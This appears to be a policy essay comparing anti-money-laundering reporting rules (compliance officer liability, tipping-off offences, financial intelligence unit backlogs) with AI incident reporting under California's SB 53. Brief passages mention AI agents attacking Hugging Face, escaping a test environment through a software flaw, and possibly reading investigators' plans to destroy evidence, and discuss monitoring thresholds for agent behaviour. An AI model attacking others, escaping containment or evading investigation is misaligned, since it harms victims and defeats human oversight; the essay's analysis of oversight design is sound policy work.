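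In a 2026 British case, the FCA banned Kasim Garipoglu, the owner and former chief executive of an online trading firm, for undermining its anti-laundering controls and repeatedly overruling people who told him his instructions were illegal. Members of the London compliance team had raised serious concerns. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Notice in a nutshell* concludes that such a team needs enough authority to stop one individual from breaking the rules.

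US enforcement against compliance chiefs may soon ease. Law360's *Compliance Chiefs' Enforcement Risks Didn't Ease Up In 2025* reported that their risks had not fallen that year, but that experts expected the Trump administration to rely less on charging officers with failure to supervise.

### The argument for liability

Haider's case illustrates the argument for personal liability well. He had the power to close the suspicious outlets, and his fraud team was telling him to do it, but closing them would have annoyed the sales department and he faced no consequences at the time for leaving them open. An officer who risks a fine and a ban has a reason to confront the sales department. She can also tell a sales manager that she won't risk her career for him, which he may understand even if he won't listen to a lecture on money laundering.

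Personal liability also makes it harder to claim ignorance. Section 331 punishes even negligent failures to report, so a British officer gains nothing by leaving the auditors' report unread. A fine on the firm affects her less, since she may have left before the firm is fined.

Jamal El-Hindi, acting director of FinCEN when Haider settled, argued that punishing Haider "strengthens the compliance profession", because one officer's egregious conduct would otherwise damage the reputation of thousands of good ones. One would expect an enforcement agency to say this, but many compliance officers would presumably agree about a case as bad as Haider's.

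### The argument against

The New York City Bar Association's *Framework for Chief Compliance Officer Liability in the Financial Sector* (2023) argues the opposite. The law holds a compliance officer responsible for the behavior of people she cannot control, and nothing guarantees her a minimum budget. She must often decide quickly, on incomplete facts and with little guidance from regulators. The association doubts that penalties deter mistakes made under such conditions, and thinks they may cause more violations. Some officers will leave for consulting or legal work, where they face less personal risk, and others will stay out of the business decisions that regulators want them involved in.

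Officers may also file to protect themselves. The bank pays most of the cost of an unnecessary report, but the officer alone would go to prison for failing to file a required one, so she has a stronger incentive to over-report than the bank does.

Another worry is that personal liability gives the firm a scapegoat. The FCA pursued both Smith and Sonali's chief executive, Mohammad Prodhan, who it said had failed to oversee and resource Smith's function properly. It first proposed to fine Prodhan £76,400, more than four times what Smith paid. In 2022 it settled for a public censure because, although it still thought a fine appropriate, nearly ten years had passed since the misconduct (Willkie, 2022). Prodhan therefore paid nothing for failing to give Smith enough staff, even though Smith, who was overworked, was fined and lost his profession.

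The bar association would keep liability, but it proposes 12 non-binding factors for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, to consider before charging a compliance officer. One applies to every case, six to "wholesale failures" of compliance, one to fraud and four to obstruction. For a wholesale failure, the SEC would ask whether the officer made no good-faith effort, whether the failure concerned a central part of the compliance programme, and whether it lasted or the officer had several chances to fix it. It would also ask whether the officer broke a specific obligation on which the SEC had given guidance, and whether anything made the officer's conduct worse, such as ignoring an earlier warning.

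Three factors would count in the officer's favour: obstacles inside the firm, voluntary disclosure and cooperation, and good-faith work on policies. The obstacles include ranking below comparable officers, having no say in important decisions, lacking the authority to have prevented the misconduct, and having too few resources.

The framework covers SEC-regulated firms and expressly leaves out the special concerns of bank officers, but it helps distinguish the three cases. It would do little to protect Haider and LaFontaine, who both held senior positions and had received explicit warnings. Haider could also have closed the outlets himself. Smith could point to his workload and lack of support, though the repeated audit warnings and his reassurances to the board would count heavily against him. A regulator using these factors might well still have fined all three. The factors would matter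 more for an officer who asked for staff, was refused, and recorded the refusal.

The association wrote the framework with trade groups for the securities and investment industries, so it isn't neutral. The NSCP (2023), a society of American compliance professionals, supports the framework but wants regulators to examine earlier and more closely whether the firm gave its officer proper support, resources and authority.

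### What officers say, and what they do

Compliance officers worry about personal liability. When the law firm DLA Piper surveyed in-house lawyers and compliance chiefs in 2016, 81% were concerned about it, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *Survey Finds Potential Personal Liability Impacting Compliance Profession*. *Compliance Officer Working Conditions, Stress & Mental Health* (2025), from the same publication, surveyed more than 300 self-described compliance workers. Half agreed that the threat of personal liability was a stressor, and 29% disagreed. One respondent feared that after a mistake "the feds are going to hold you individually accountable".

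More of them, 70%, found the pace of changing regulations stressful. Only 27% thought their firm's compliance programme had adequate resources, and 49% thought it had the power to function effectively. The 20% who were actively job-hunting were looking for another role in compliance, so the survey doesn't show liability driving people out of the profession. However, people who had already left would not appear in the sample.

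Such surveys measure worry, and only roughly. *Perceptions of Money Laundering and of the Legitimacy of AML* (Levi, 2024) reviewed two decades of them and concluded that they do not form an organised body of knowledge, because the questions differ from place to place and the respondents are often whoever was easiest to reach. A 1998 survey of British reporting officers had an 18% response rate and did not report the number of respondents.

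Interviews give slightly more direct evidence of behaviour. Bello, in *Improving Anti-Money Laundering Compliance*, used interviews about reporting officers in British banks to develop a "self-protecting theory" of how they comply, which fits the idea of defensive reporting. Menz (2023), in *It is best to say nothing at all*, interviewed British compliance professionals and found that widespread misunderstanding of the tipping-off offence also appears to cause poor reports and over-reporting. The two explanations overlap, since individuals are also criminally liable for tipping off. But clearer guidance could correct a misunderstanding without changing any penalty.

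The best evidence on how accountability affects managers comes from studies of senior executives generally. For *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (2024), Hickman and Brener interviewed senior insiders eight years after the senior managers regime began. Some described more careful decisions and clearer records, while others described managers who "lawyer up" or avoid risk to protect themselves. To the researchers' surprise, the general view was that the regime had made little difference to recruitment and retention. Interviewees did not support stories of candidates demanding "danger money", although some thought the regime put off candidates for non-executive directorships. Their journal article, *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025), adds that firms worked intensely on the regime when it arrived in 2016, and that regulators' attention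 has since moved elsewhere.

British regulators are more enthusiastic. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, drew on a survey of 140 firms and individual senior managers for its *Evaluation of SMCR 2020* (2020). Around 95% of firms thought the regime was improving individual behaviour, according to DLA Piper's *PRA evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime*. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, puts the number of firms at 120 and says this was less than a tenth of those the regime covered. Firms also have a reason to be positive when answering their own supervisor.

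In *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh (2023) studied an Australian regime similar to Britain's, using a survey and 41 interviews in 15 organisations. They found that senior executives felt more accountable and became more diligent, which agrees with earlier experiments on accountability. This is probably the strongest study in favour of liability, though it relies on what executives and their subordinates said about their work.

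None of this research measures suspicious activity reports. Nobody seems to have compared the quality of reports from officers who face personal penalties with that of reports from similar officers who don't. The Italian inspection study did examine reports, but the pressure there fell mainly on banks. *Reorienting the lens*, a paper on money laundering prevention officers, calls for a new research agenda on their experience because policymakers know so little about it. It's reasonable to believe that personal accountability makes senior people keep better records and take more care, and that fears of a mass exit were exaggerated. We don't yet know whether personal accountability improves the designated officer's reports.

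### What an AI company would need first

SB 53's penalty falls on the company and varies with the severity of the violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The maximum of $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any developer large enough to face it, which gives people inside the company little reason to fight for an awkward report. A personal penalty might give them more reason, but copying one from banking today would punish people for failures they had no power to prevent.

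The officer would first need authority to send a report without the chief executive's permission. At an AI company, the team waiting to release a model would put pressure on the officer, as MoneyGram's sales department did on Haider. He gave in even though he had the authority to decide, and an officer without it would be even less able to resist. A statute could place the duty to report on the officer personally, as section 331 does, and make it an offence for anyone else to obstruct her. Garipoglu ignored his compliance staff's objections to his instructions, so a penalty aimed only at compliance staff would not have applied to him.

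The officer's budget and control over the monitoring matter just as much. Software that watches AI agents can flag far more odd behaviour than people can read, so somebody has to choose how sensitive to make it. If engineers set the threshold to match the number of reviewers, they repeat U.S. Bank's mistake. The officer should either set the threshold herself, with money to hire enough reviewers, or not be blamed for the flags it suppressed.

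An AI officer would also need a way to bypass an executive who refuses to listen. The FCA could fault Smith for staying silent because he had several people to tell, including the regulator in confidence. An AI officer should have regular access to the board, including meetings without the chief executive, and a named official to call. SB 53 already requires anonymous internal channels and forbids retaliation against employees who report catastrophic risks. That helps, but an officer who has to report bad news to senior management every month also needs protection for ordinary disagreements.

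The law would also have to be clearer. The bar association argues that an officer should not be penalized for a reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous rule, and SB 53's phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" is ambiguous. Until California publishes guidance with worked examples, a personal penalty should probably cover only concealment, false statements and ignoring repeated warnings. Those were the worst features of the banking cases, and an officer can avoid them without reporting every flag.

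Banning reporting officers at AI developers would require a new system of regulatory approval. The FCA could remove Smith from his profession because British financial firms need a regulator's approval to appoint a reporting officer. No AI regulator in California or the EU approves such appointments, so a developer could keep a disgraced officer in the same job.

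## What do secrecy rules about reports achieve, and what do they cost?

A British designated officer can go to prison for failing to report a suspicion or for telling the wrong person about one. William Osmond, the senior partner of a law firm and its money laundering reporting officer, made the second mistake. In June 2018 an investigator from the Serious Fraud Office phoned him about £4 million that had passed through the firm's bank account to help buy a house in Mayfair. Osmond phoned the client the next day, and six days later he flew to Malta, where the client lived, to discuss it in person.

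A jury convicted him in 2023 of tipping off and of forging a letter he had given to the investigators. He received a nine-month prison sentence, suspended for 18 months. He was probably the first solicitor prosecuted for tipping off, according to the Law Gazette.

### What the offence covers

Section 333A of the Proceeds of Crime Act, headed *Tipping off*, contains two offences. The first is revealing that someone has made a report to the police, the tax authority, the NCA or the firm's own designated officer. The second is revealing that a money-laundering investigation is under way or being considered. Both apply only if the information came to the person through business in the regulated sector and revealing it is likely to prejudice an investigation. The maximum sentence is two years.

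The first offence can apply before a report leaves the bank. Suppose the clerk reports the café's £40,000 internally and then tells the owner that she has had to mention it to the compliance officer. She may already have committed a crime, because the owner could now move his money or shred his invoices before any investigation starts.

*R v William Osmond* (2026) is the Court of Appeal's first judgment on the second offence. The person told need not be the suspect. Prosecutors must show that harm to the investigation was likely when the defendant spoke, and that the defendant knew or suspected this, but they need not show that any harm followed.

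Osmond's lawyer argued that the offence did not fit, because Osmond had learned of the investigation from the investigators and not through his business. The appeal judges replied that the source made no difference, since Osmond received the information as his client's solicitor. The lawyer also pointed out that the investigation was already famous. The Serious Fraud Office had been investigating the mining company ENRC for years, and the questions about the house were part of that inquiry. But Osmond's client did not know that investigators were interested in the house, and the trial judge had told the jury that disclosing something means telling the listener what he does not already know. The appeal judges praised her directions and refused Osmond permission to appeal. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *R v Osmond [2026]* (2026), thinks the judgment leaves open whether talking about a fully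 public investigation is an offence at all.

Section 333B of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* exempts some conversations from the secrecy rules. Employees of the same firm may talk to one another about a report. Banks in the same group may do so too, if the bank receiving the information is in Britain, the European Economic Area or a country with equivalent money-laundering rules. International standards also allow a lawyer or accountant to try to talk a client out of a crime. CFATF, the Caribbean body that promotes those standards, says this does not count as tipping off.

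American law is stricter in one important way, because it bans disclosure even when that would not harm an investigation. The statute on govinfo forbids a bank and its current or former staff and contractors to tell anyone involved in a transaction that the bank has reported it, or to reveal anything that would show this. The ban covers voluntary reports too, and it binds government officials except where their duties require disclosure. A clerk in Ohio who warns the café owner about a report therefore breaks the law even if nobody would ever have investigated the owner. Under a narrow exception for job references, a bank that is asked about a former employee by another bank may pass on facts that it also put in a report, provided it does not mention the report.

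### Protecting investigations and protecting reporters

Secrecy about reports is meant to protect investigations. The judges in Osmond's case thought that telling the target was "inherently likely" to cause harm, because he might destroy evidence or try to escape justice.

Secrecy also protects the people who report. A customer who never hears about a report cannot sue over it or threaten the clerk who wrote it. Recommendation 21 of the Financial Action Task Force accordingly combines legal protection for those who report with a ban on warning the subject, as described in *Recommendation 21*, an explainer in the St Lucian newspaper The Voice.

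British law protects investigations more directly than it protects those who file reports. Section 333A applies only while disclosure could harm an investigation, so it may not stop someone from naming the bank that reported a customer after the case is over. The American ban has no such limit, so it better protects the clerk who filed the report but places a greater burden on everyone else.

The number of investigations that secrecy has saved is hard to know, because nobody can observe what an unwarned suspect would have done if warned. Osmond's lawyer argued that prosecutors had never shown that the warning changed the answers the Serious Fraud Office received, but the judges replied that prosecutors did not have to show this.

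### Customers who cannot find out why

The drawbacks of secrecy are easier to see than the benefits. In 2006 Jayesh Shah, a customer of HSBC's private bank in London, tried to send $28 million to Switzerland. The bank suspected that the money came from crime and asked the authorities for consent. It made four more reports over the next five months, and each time it delayed his payments while it waited, according to the law firm Brett Wilson. The bank told him only that it was complying with its legal obligations.

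Shah and his wife owed money to a former employee and gave him this explanation for the delay. The employee was dissatisfied and told the authorities in Zimbabwe, as Mondaq recounts. The authorities concluded that Britain must suspect the couple of money laundering and began their own investigation. Another Mondaq account says they froze and then seized the couple's investments, with losses estimated at more than $300 million.

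The British authorities had consented to every payment, but the couple could hardly use this to answer the rumour because the bank would not discuss its reports with them. The bank's careful wording had not hidden its suspicion, and its silence then made the suspicion harder to dispel.

The couple sued and lost at trial in the High Court in *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2012). The judge held that a bank may delay a payment while it waits for consent, and that it need not tell the customer the details of what it reported to the authorities. It must refuse to give those details if doing so might amount to tipping off, according to a summary by the LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors. Standing, in the magazine *Leasing Life*, adds that the judge thought a duty to explain would discourage banks from reporting. The judge also found that the bank's delays had not caused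 the couple's losses. The case is therefore poor evidence of how much harm secrecy does, but it shows how an unexplained delay can harm someone far from the bank.

Going to court while the money is stuck doesn't help the customer either. In *K Ltd v National Westminster Bank Plc & Ors* (2006), a company asked the Court of Appeal to order its bank to pay. According to the LCCSA, the judges held that they should not compel a bank to commit a crime. Mondaq reports that they also refused to let the company's lawyer cross-examine the employee who formed the suspicion, because they regarded suspicion as entirely subjective. The judges acknowledged the interference with trade, but the case digest *K Ltd v National Westminster Bank Plc and others* quotes them as saying Parliament had decided that "a limited interference is to be tolerated" to keep money laundering in check. That interference may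 still be serious for a company that can't pay its suppliers for several weeks.

Some banks decide that a suspicious customer is too much trouble and close the account. *Tipping off*, guidance on that offence from the Australian agency AUSTRAC, recommends that they give a genuine reason that does not reveal the suspicion. They might say that the customer's business is outside the bank's "risk appetite", or that he did not answer its questions. An honest customer who is given the first reason can't tell what made the bank suspicious, so he can't correct any mistake behind it.

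A bank can avoid part of this problem by asking the customer questions before it reports. In one of AUSTRAC's examples, a bank notices that a customer who usually receives wages and welfare payments is now getting many small deposits labelled "gift" and "tickets". An employee rings him and asks where the money comes from, explaining that the bank must follow up significant changes in an account. AUSTRAC does not regard this as tipping off. The café owner could have answered a call like that by sending the papers for his flat in Spain.

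### Silence inside and between banks

Launderers move money between banks and countries, so a bank that is not allowed to discuss its reports sees only part of a scheme. Section 333B lets a London bank tell a sister company in Madrid about the café owner. The exemption does not cover a sister company in a country without equivalent rules, where the group may most need to warn its own staff.

American banks faced a similar problem, and in January 2021 Congress ordered the Treasury to set up a pilot programme that would let a bank tell its foreign branches and affiliates about its reports. Congress limited the programme to three years, with a possible extension of up to two more, and barred sharing with branches and affiliates in certain countries. FATF had already revised Recommendation 21 in 2017 to clarify how the ban on tipping off fits with its rules on sharing information within a financial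 group.

Unrelated banks have an even harder time warning one another. The Australian law firm MinterEllison says in *Imminent changes to tipping off prohibitions in AML/CTF Act* that Australia's old rule could obstruct banks from sharing warnings about scams. If a swindler opens accounts at four banks, each may discover him separately, after he has taken money through the others.

Staff often complain that they never learn what became of their reports, and secrecy law gets too much of the blame. British law lets the designated officer tell an employee whether he passed her report to the National Crime Agency, because they work for the same firm. Often he says nothing because he has heard nothing himself. The tipping-off offence does not explain why detectives tell him nothing either, since it applies to people who learned of a report through regulated business, and detectives don't learn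 of reports that way.

A 2021 provision of US law, reproduced on the legal research site Counsel Stack, requires FinCEN to tell each bank periodically, in summary form, which of its reports proved useful. But FinCEN need not disclose anything about an "ongoing or closed investigation". That covers every investigation, so FinCEN can withhold almost any example a bank could learn from.

### Australia changes the test

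Until March 2025, an Australian bank committed an offence if it told almost anyone except AUSTRAC about a report, whether or not telling them could do any harm. Parliament had added exceptions for particular situations, and by 2024 there were nine, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 18, 2024-25*.

Since 31 March 2025, a disclosure has been an offence only if it "would or could reasonably be expected to" prejudice an investigation. The bill cut the exceptions from nine to two. One covers lawyers and accountants who try to dissuade a client from crime, and the other covers regulated businesses that share information with one another under conditions set in regulations. The maximum sentence is two years, as in Britain.

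AUSTRAC's chief executive, Brendan Thomas, gave the reasons for the change on the day it took effect. He said the old law was almost 20 years old, another 100,000 businesses were about to come under the regime, and sharing information within and between businesses helps to stop money laundering. A rule that made it a crime to consult the wrong colleague or adviser would have suited newcomers such as small estate agencies badly.

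According to AUSTRAC's guidance, the new test generally allows a bank to discuss reports with consultants repairing its controls or with a company considering buying it. The bank can also tell a scam victim what she needs to know to recover her money, if this is unlikely to harm an investigation. The old law restricted disclosure to all these people much as it did to the suspect.

The disadvantage is uncertainty. The Law Council of Australia, which represents lawyers, complained that the wording was unclear and wanted examples in the bill. AUSTRAC has since included some in its guidance, though only the courts can decide whether they are right. In one example, which AUSTRAC classes as tipping off, a regular customer at a pub has begun feeding cash into gambling machines and cashing out without playing. An attendant and a manager discuss reporting him in front of a colleague who is friendly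 with him and has had no training. The colleague tells him, and he moves to another state.

According to the guidance, staff can also commit the offence without knowing that a disclosure will harm an investigation, or even that an investigation exists. The British offence Osmond committed requires the speaker to know or suspect that harm is likely. Australia now punishes fewer kinds of disclosure, but a careless employee may still be at greater legal risk there than in Britain.

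### Who could be tipped off about an AI incident?

A developer can suspect a user much as a bank suspects a customer. Suppose monitoring shows that a user has spent several weeks asking a model how to grow a dangerous pathogen, hiding the purpose a little better each time. If the developer reports him to the police and tells him, he can destroy his materials and continue with another company's model. A ban on warning him would make sense here because it serves the original purpose of secrecy.

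A secrecy rule would leave the developer to choose between serving a person it believes to be dangerous and closing his account, which would show him that something is wrong. A British bank can hold a suspect payment while the authorities decide whether to consent, but the AI reporting laws give developers no comparable arrangement.

When the developer's own system has failed, by contrast, the developer is both the author and the subject of the report. It can't be tipped off about a report it has just filed because, in the terms of Osmond's case, it would learn nothing new. Keeping the report secret would do little for the investigation but would withhold facts from other people who need them. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face needed to know what the agents had reached, and other developers needed to know whether their own test systems had the same weakness.

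Even when a company reports itself, it may have reason to keep the report from someone involved. An engineer may have stolen the model's weights, or a manager may have ordered staff to delete logs, and either could destroy evidence if warned. AI agents may pose a similar risk because they often have access to a company's files and messages, so investigators would be wise to keep their plans off any system the agents can read. These risks justify temporarily limiting what some people inside the company know, but not keeping the victim or other developers uninformed.

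### What SB 53 keeps secret

California's SB 53 imposes a very different kind of secrecy from the tipping-off offence. It exempts incident reports from the public records law, so a journalist has no right under that law to get one from the state. But the reporting section, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, does not forbid the developer from disclosing a report. A company can publish its report the day it files it, or warn a user that it has reported them, though other criminal laws may apply if it does.

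| Law | Who must keep quiet | Must the disclosure threaten an investigation? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, section 333A | Anyone who learned of the report or investigation through regulated business | Yes, and the speaker must know or suspect it |
| United States, bank reports | The bank, its current and former staff and contractors, and officials | No |
| Australia, since March 2025 | Regulated businesses, their current and former staff, and people AUSTRAC has ordered to give information | Yes, as a reasonable person would expect |
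| California SB 53 | Nobody at the developer; the state may withhold its copy | No such test |

SB 53 therefore lets the developer decide how much the public learns. A company will probably publish an account of its response if it is proud of it, but it can file only the short form and tell the public nothing if it is embarrassed.

Before officials pass a report to other parts of government, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. The law does not list victims or other developers as recipients. An official who reads about a flaw that probably also exists in a rival's model has no clear way to warn the rival under this section of the law.

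The state's anonymised yearly summary will go to the legislature and the governor, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Anonymity will be difficult because so few companies train frontier models. If the summary mentioned hundreds of agents attacking another company, readers would know which developer was involved. But they could learn nothing from a summary that said only that the state had reviewed one incident of deception.

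The summary has to cover only critical safety incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed. The office decided that the Hugging Face attack was not a critical safety incident, so the first summary could leave it out, even though it is the best-known AI incident of 2026.

Banking law requires more sharing of general lessons than SB 53 does, even though it is much stricter about keeping individual reports secret. The same American statute that forbids a bank to reveal a report also requires FinCEN to publish information on threats and trends at least twice a year. FinCEN must describe the techniques that launderers use and, where appropriate, include data that banks can feed into their detection software. SB 53 has no comparable requirement to publish information on how models fail. California could add one without releasing individual incident reports.

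### The case for confidentiality

The strongest reason to keep an AI incident confidential is that it involves a flaw nobody has fixed. If agents escaped a test environment through a weakness in widely used software, a full public account would explain the method to anyone who wanted to repeat it. During the short period before the flaw is fixed, few people besides the developer and the software's maker need the details.

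Protecting trade secrets is a valid but weaker reason for keeping reports secret. The logs an investigator would want could reveal how a company trains its models, which customers it serves and what it plans to release, all of which would be useful to a competitor. But the public seldom needs the logs. A plain account of what the model did, which safeguard failed and who was harmed would reveal much less.

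Confidentiality may also encourage companies to report. The judge in Shah's case worried that banks would report less if they had to explain themselves to customers. A developer has more to fear, since its report describes its own failure. The law requires it to report anyway, but the state can rarely detect an incident that a company has kept to itself, and California's penalty is small. It is probably worth giving companies some protection from immediate publicity in exchange for franker reports.

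These reasons mostly weaken with time, yet SB 53's exemption has no end date. A report stays exempt even after the developer has fixed the flaw and released two newer models. A better rule might protect the full report for a fixed period and then require the state to publish an account of the incident, unless the developer shows that the danger remains. Victims should not have to wait for that account, because they need to change passwords or check their records at once and can do so without learning how the model works.

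### Updates to staff who raise concerns

SB 53 treats employees better than banking law does. Besides the anonymous channels that the Future of Privacy Forum describes, the Act's provisions in California's Labor Code require a large developer to send anyone who has used its internal channel a monthly update on the progress of its investigation and the actions it has taken in response. A bank clerk has no equivalent right under the British and American reporting rules.

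An engineer who hears nothing for three months may reasonably conclude that the company has buried her concern. An update lets her object if the investigators have misunderstood the problem, and she can go to the state if the answers remain poor. But the company writes the update and could say very little in it. The law may also not cover some employees. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility for its protections.

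Updates need more care when the concern is about a person. If an engineer has reported a colleague for copying model weights, a detailed update could reach the colleague through office gossip, much as the news reached the gambler in AUSTRAC's pub example. The company could tell the engineer that it has taken the matter seriously and passed it to the right people, and share the rest later. If she has reported a fault in the model, the company has much less reason to withhold details.

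## Can the authorities handle the reports they receive?

Switzerland's FIU, the Money Laundering Reporting Office (MROS), received 21,087 suspicious activity reports in 2025, 39.3% more than in 2024 and almost four times as many as in 2020, according to MROS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The office had the equivalent of 57 full-time staff. If they shared the reports equally, each would get about three every two working days, which would leave time to read them properly.

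FinCEN has too few staff to read every report carefully. American institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, and FinCEN's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027* puts its staff that year at the equivalent of 259 full-time employees. If they divided the reports equally, each would get about 74 per working day, or one every six and a half minutes. Many of those employees also write regulations, run computer systems or bring cases against banks, so they would have even less time for each report.

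| Authority | Reports in 2025 | Full-time staff | Reports per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|
| MROS, Switzerland | 21,087 | 57 | 370 |
| FinCEN, United States | 4.8 million | 259 | 18,500 |
| FIU-Nederland | 3.06 million | 110 | 27,800 |

The last column understates the load on analysts, because it counts everyone who works there. At MROS, only three of the six divisions analyse incoming reports. The countries also count different things. The Dutch figure, from FIU-Nederland's *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), is a count of unusual transactions, while one Swiss report may cover several accounts. About 60% of the Dutch transactions came in because they met a fixed rule, without anyone having to form a suspicion. The Dutch FIU judged 92,043 transactions suspicious that year, about 3% of the number reported. (The Dutch staff number comes from a survey that MROS carried out in the winter of 2024–25.)

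Britain's FIU received 866,616 reports in the year to March 2025 (National Crime Agency, *SARs Annual Report Annexes*). Germany's received 374,693 in 2025, covering 3.2 million transactions (Boffa, 2026, *Reports of suspicion surge by 40% in Germany*).

In the United States, reports rose from 4.3 million to 4.8 million between the 2022 and 2025 fiscal years, while FinCEN's staff fell from 286 to 259. *Fincen's failure to write whistleblower rules damages its mission*, an opinion article in American Banker, put its staff at 244 in November 2025. The administration has asked Congress for 42 more posts in 2027. Twenty would go to reducing the burden of the rules on banks, ten to a new law on digital currencies, and only four to a new group of analysts, who would work on child trafficking and abuse.

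MROS asked six FIUs of similar size about their problems, and most said they were receiving more reports while having limited staff and money. MROS concluded that hiring alone could not solve this, and that units also needed automation and better data. It also noted that Luxembourg's FIU has 80 staff and Hong Kong's has 100, so it presumably wants more staff too.

### The German backlog

Germany made one unit filter every report before that unit could handle them. Until June 2017, banks sent their reports to the state police, with a copy to a small FIU inside the Federal Criminal Police Office. The government then moved the FIU to the customs service, under the finance ministry, and had banks report only to the FIU. The idea was sensible, since specialists would discard the weak reports and send the rest to the police and prosecutors.

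The new unit had too few experienced analysts and limited access to police records. At first, many reports arrived by fax, and staff had to enter them by hand. Within months, tens of thousands of reports were waiting. Under the old system, a local detective might have picked up a report that the FIU had missed, but now a report that stayed in the queue did not reach anyone who could investigate.

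In July 2020, prosecutors from Osnabrück searched the FIU's offices because they suspected its staff of obstructing justice by not passing reports on. In one case, a bank had reported payments of more than €1 million to Africa in 2018 and said it suspected links to arms dealing, drugs and terrorism. The FIU noted the report but did not forward it, so the police had no chance to stop the payments. The prosecutors searched the finance and justice ministries in September 2021, a few weeks before a general election in which the finance minister, Olaf Scholz, was running for chancellor. They dropped the investigation in 2023 without charging anyone.

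The backlog remained after the searches, and the FIU's head left at the end of 2022 after it emerged that about 100,000 reports were still waiting. Part of the problem was legal, because the unit had been choosing which reports to examine according to risk and its critics doubted that the law let it set the others aside. Parliament explicitly authorized this risk-based approach in late 2023.

The unit also tried to receive fewer reports. In 2023 it agreed guidance with BaFin, the financial regulator, on situations that banks do not normally need to report. Reports fell from about 323,000 in 2023 to 266,000 in 2024, while the number of analyses the FIU sent to other authorities rose by about 8%, according to FIU Deutschland's *Jahresbericht 2024*.

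The improvement in volume lasted at most one more year. In 2025, reports rose by 41%, mainly from banks, and digital banks accounted for 29% of the total. The number of analyses fell by 24%, to 67,024, according to PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025* (2026), a law blog's review of the unit's own account. The FIU says analyses fell because it now concentrates on riskier and more complicated cases, which take longer. That may well be true, but PayTechLaw notes that the unit published nothing about delays or capacity shortages, and without those figures outsiders can't tell whether it is selecting cases carefully or building up a new backlog.

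The German government is reorganising the customs service around it. A draft law of February 2026, the *Gesetz für mehr Gerechtigkeit durch die Stärkung der Zollverwaltung* (2026), would split the customs headquarters into one branch for duties and taxes and another for security and enforcement. The law is partly meant to improve Germany's record before the Financial Action Task Force examines the country in 2028.

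### Choosing what to read

An FIU that can't study every report has to decide quickly which ones need an analyst's attention. At MROS, a preliminary team receives each report, checks its format, corrects some errors by hand and makes a first assessment. It then sends the report to one of two groups of analysts. One mostly handles fraud and other cases for the cantons, Switzerland's regional governments, and the other handles federal matters such as foreign bribery, organised crime and terrorism. A simple case can go directly to a prosecutor. In 2025 MROS sent prosecutors 1,375 cases, many of which may have combined several reports, including some from earlier years.

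Much of the preliminary work is repairing bad data. MROS regularly has to reject reports because of empty fields or wrong formats, and says the problem worsened in 2025. Switzerland has passed a law that lets the federal police make the data standards binding. Germany has had mandatory formats since March 2026, and its system rejects reports with empty required fields. This saves analysts' time but delays the report, which could matter if the money is about to move.

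Both units are also automating the assessment. MROS has been testing software that scores incoming reports, and is developing another system to score the people, accounts and companies named in them. It plans to process some common types of report almost automatically, such as those on "money mules" (people who let criminals move money through their accounts). Germany's FIU uses software to look for anomalies and networks of accounts.

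Authorities also narrow the work by setting priority themes. MROS concentrates on serious crime, including human trafficking and sanctions evasion. FinCEN spent much of 2025 on Mexican cartels, fentanyl and Iran, and published alerts telling banks what to look for. Themes help analysts choose between reports, but even a good report on a crime outside them may wait a long time.

Britain has reduced one category of reports by changing the law. Banks need not ask for consent to some transactions below a threshold, which the government raised from £250 to £1,000 and then, in July 2025, to £3,000. Requests for consent have fallen steadily since peaking at about 105,000 in the year to March 2021, and the British FIU attributes part of the fall to the higher thresholds, according to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*. Raising the threshold is an easy remedy,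 because a request about £400 used to set the same seven-day deadline as one about £4 million.

Scores, themes and thresholds all leave some reports unread, and the usual way to find out what a unit is missing is to read a random sample of them. Analysts who read only high-scoring reports won't discover the serious ones that software scored too low. Suppose software gives 15,000 reports a low score and the unit reads 300 of them, picked at random. If three are serious, the best estimate is that about 150 of the 15,000 are. With so few serious cases in the sample, the true number could easily be anywhere between 30 and 440, but even that range would help the unit decide whether to trust its software.

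### Is an unread report worthless?

A report that nobody reads on arrival can still be useful, because it stays in a database where an investigator may find it years later, as the detective did in the café example. American agencies ran 2.52 million searches through FinCEN's own search tool in the 2025 fiscal year, and federal bodies with the data built into their own systems ran another 61.38 million. Many of the second group were probably automatic checks of long lists of names, so the total is a poor measure of how many reports people read. Still, these searches can check a report against many investigations without a FinCEN analyst ever opening it.

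Old reports can be useful in later investigations. During Barrakuda, a German investigation into a call-centre fraud that had cost its victims €8 million, the FIU found 110 relevant reports in its records and used them to identify 35 more people and ten shell companies. An analyst who saw only one of those reports might reasonably have put it aside.

Other countries are making their archives easier to search. Swiss prosecutors can now check whether a person, account or cryptocurrency wallet appears in MROS's database before they formally request the details. Britain's FIU widened access to its digital search service in May 2026 (UKFIU, *SARs in Action*, 2026). FinCEN planned to add AI search during 2026 that would match the meaning of a report's text, which could help an investigator who knows how a fraud works but not who committed it. The share of FinCEN's users who were satisfied with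 its search system fell from 81% in 2023 to 74% in 2024, the year FinCEN moved to a new system.

An archive of reports is much less useful when authorities need to act quickly. In 2025, Germany's FIU temporarily stopped suspicious transactions in 106 cases, worth €751.8 million in total, including €585 million in a single case. It could not have done so if it had only found the reports two years later. FinCEN has a separate rapid channel for money stolen through cybercrime. Victims and their banks reported $362.6 million through it in the 2025 fiscal year, and foreign partners froze about half.

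Storing reports is also not enough to alert the authorities to a crime. German banks and payment companies had filed several hundred reports connected with a credit-card fraud that affected more than 4.3 million cardholders, yet the fraud ran for years. PayTechLaw complains that the FIU doesn't explain why in its account of the case. The reports became useful once investigators knew what to look for, but by then the losses had passed €300 million.

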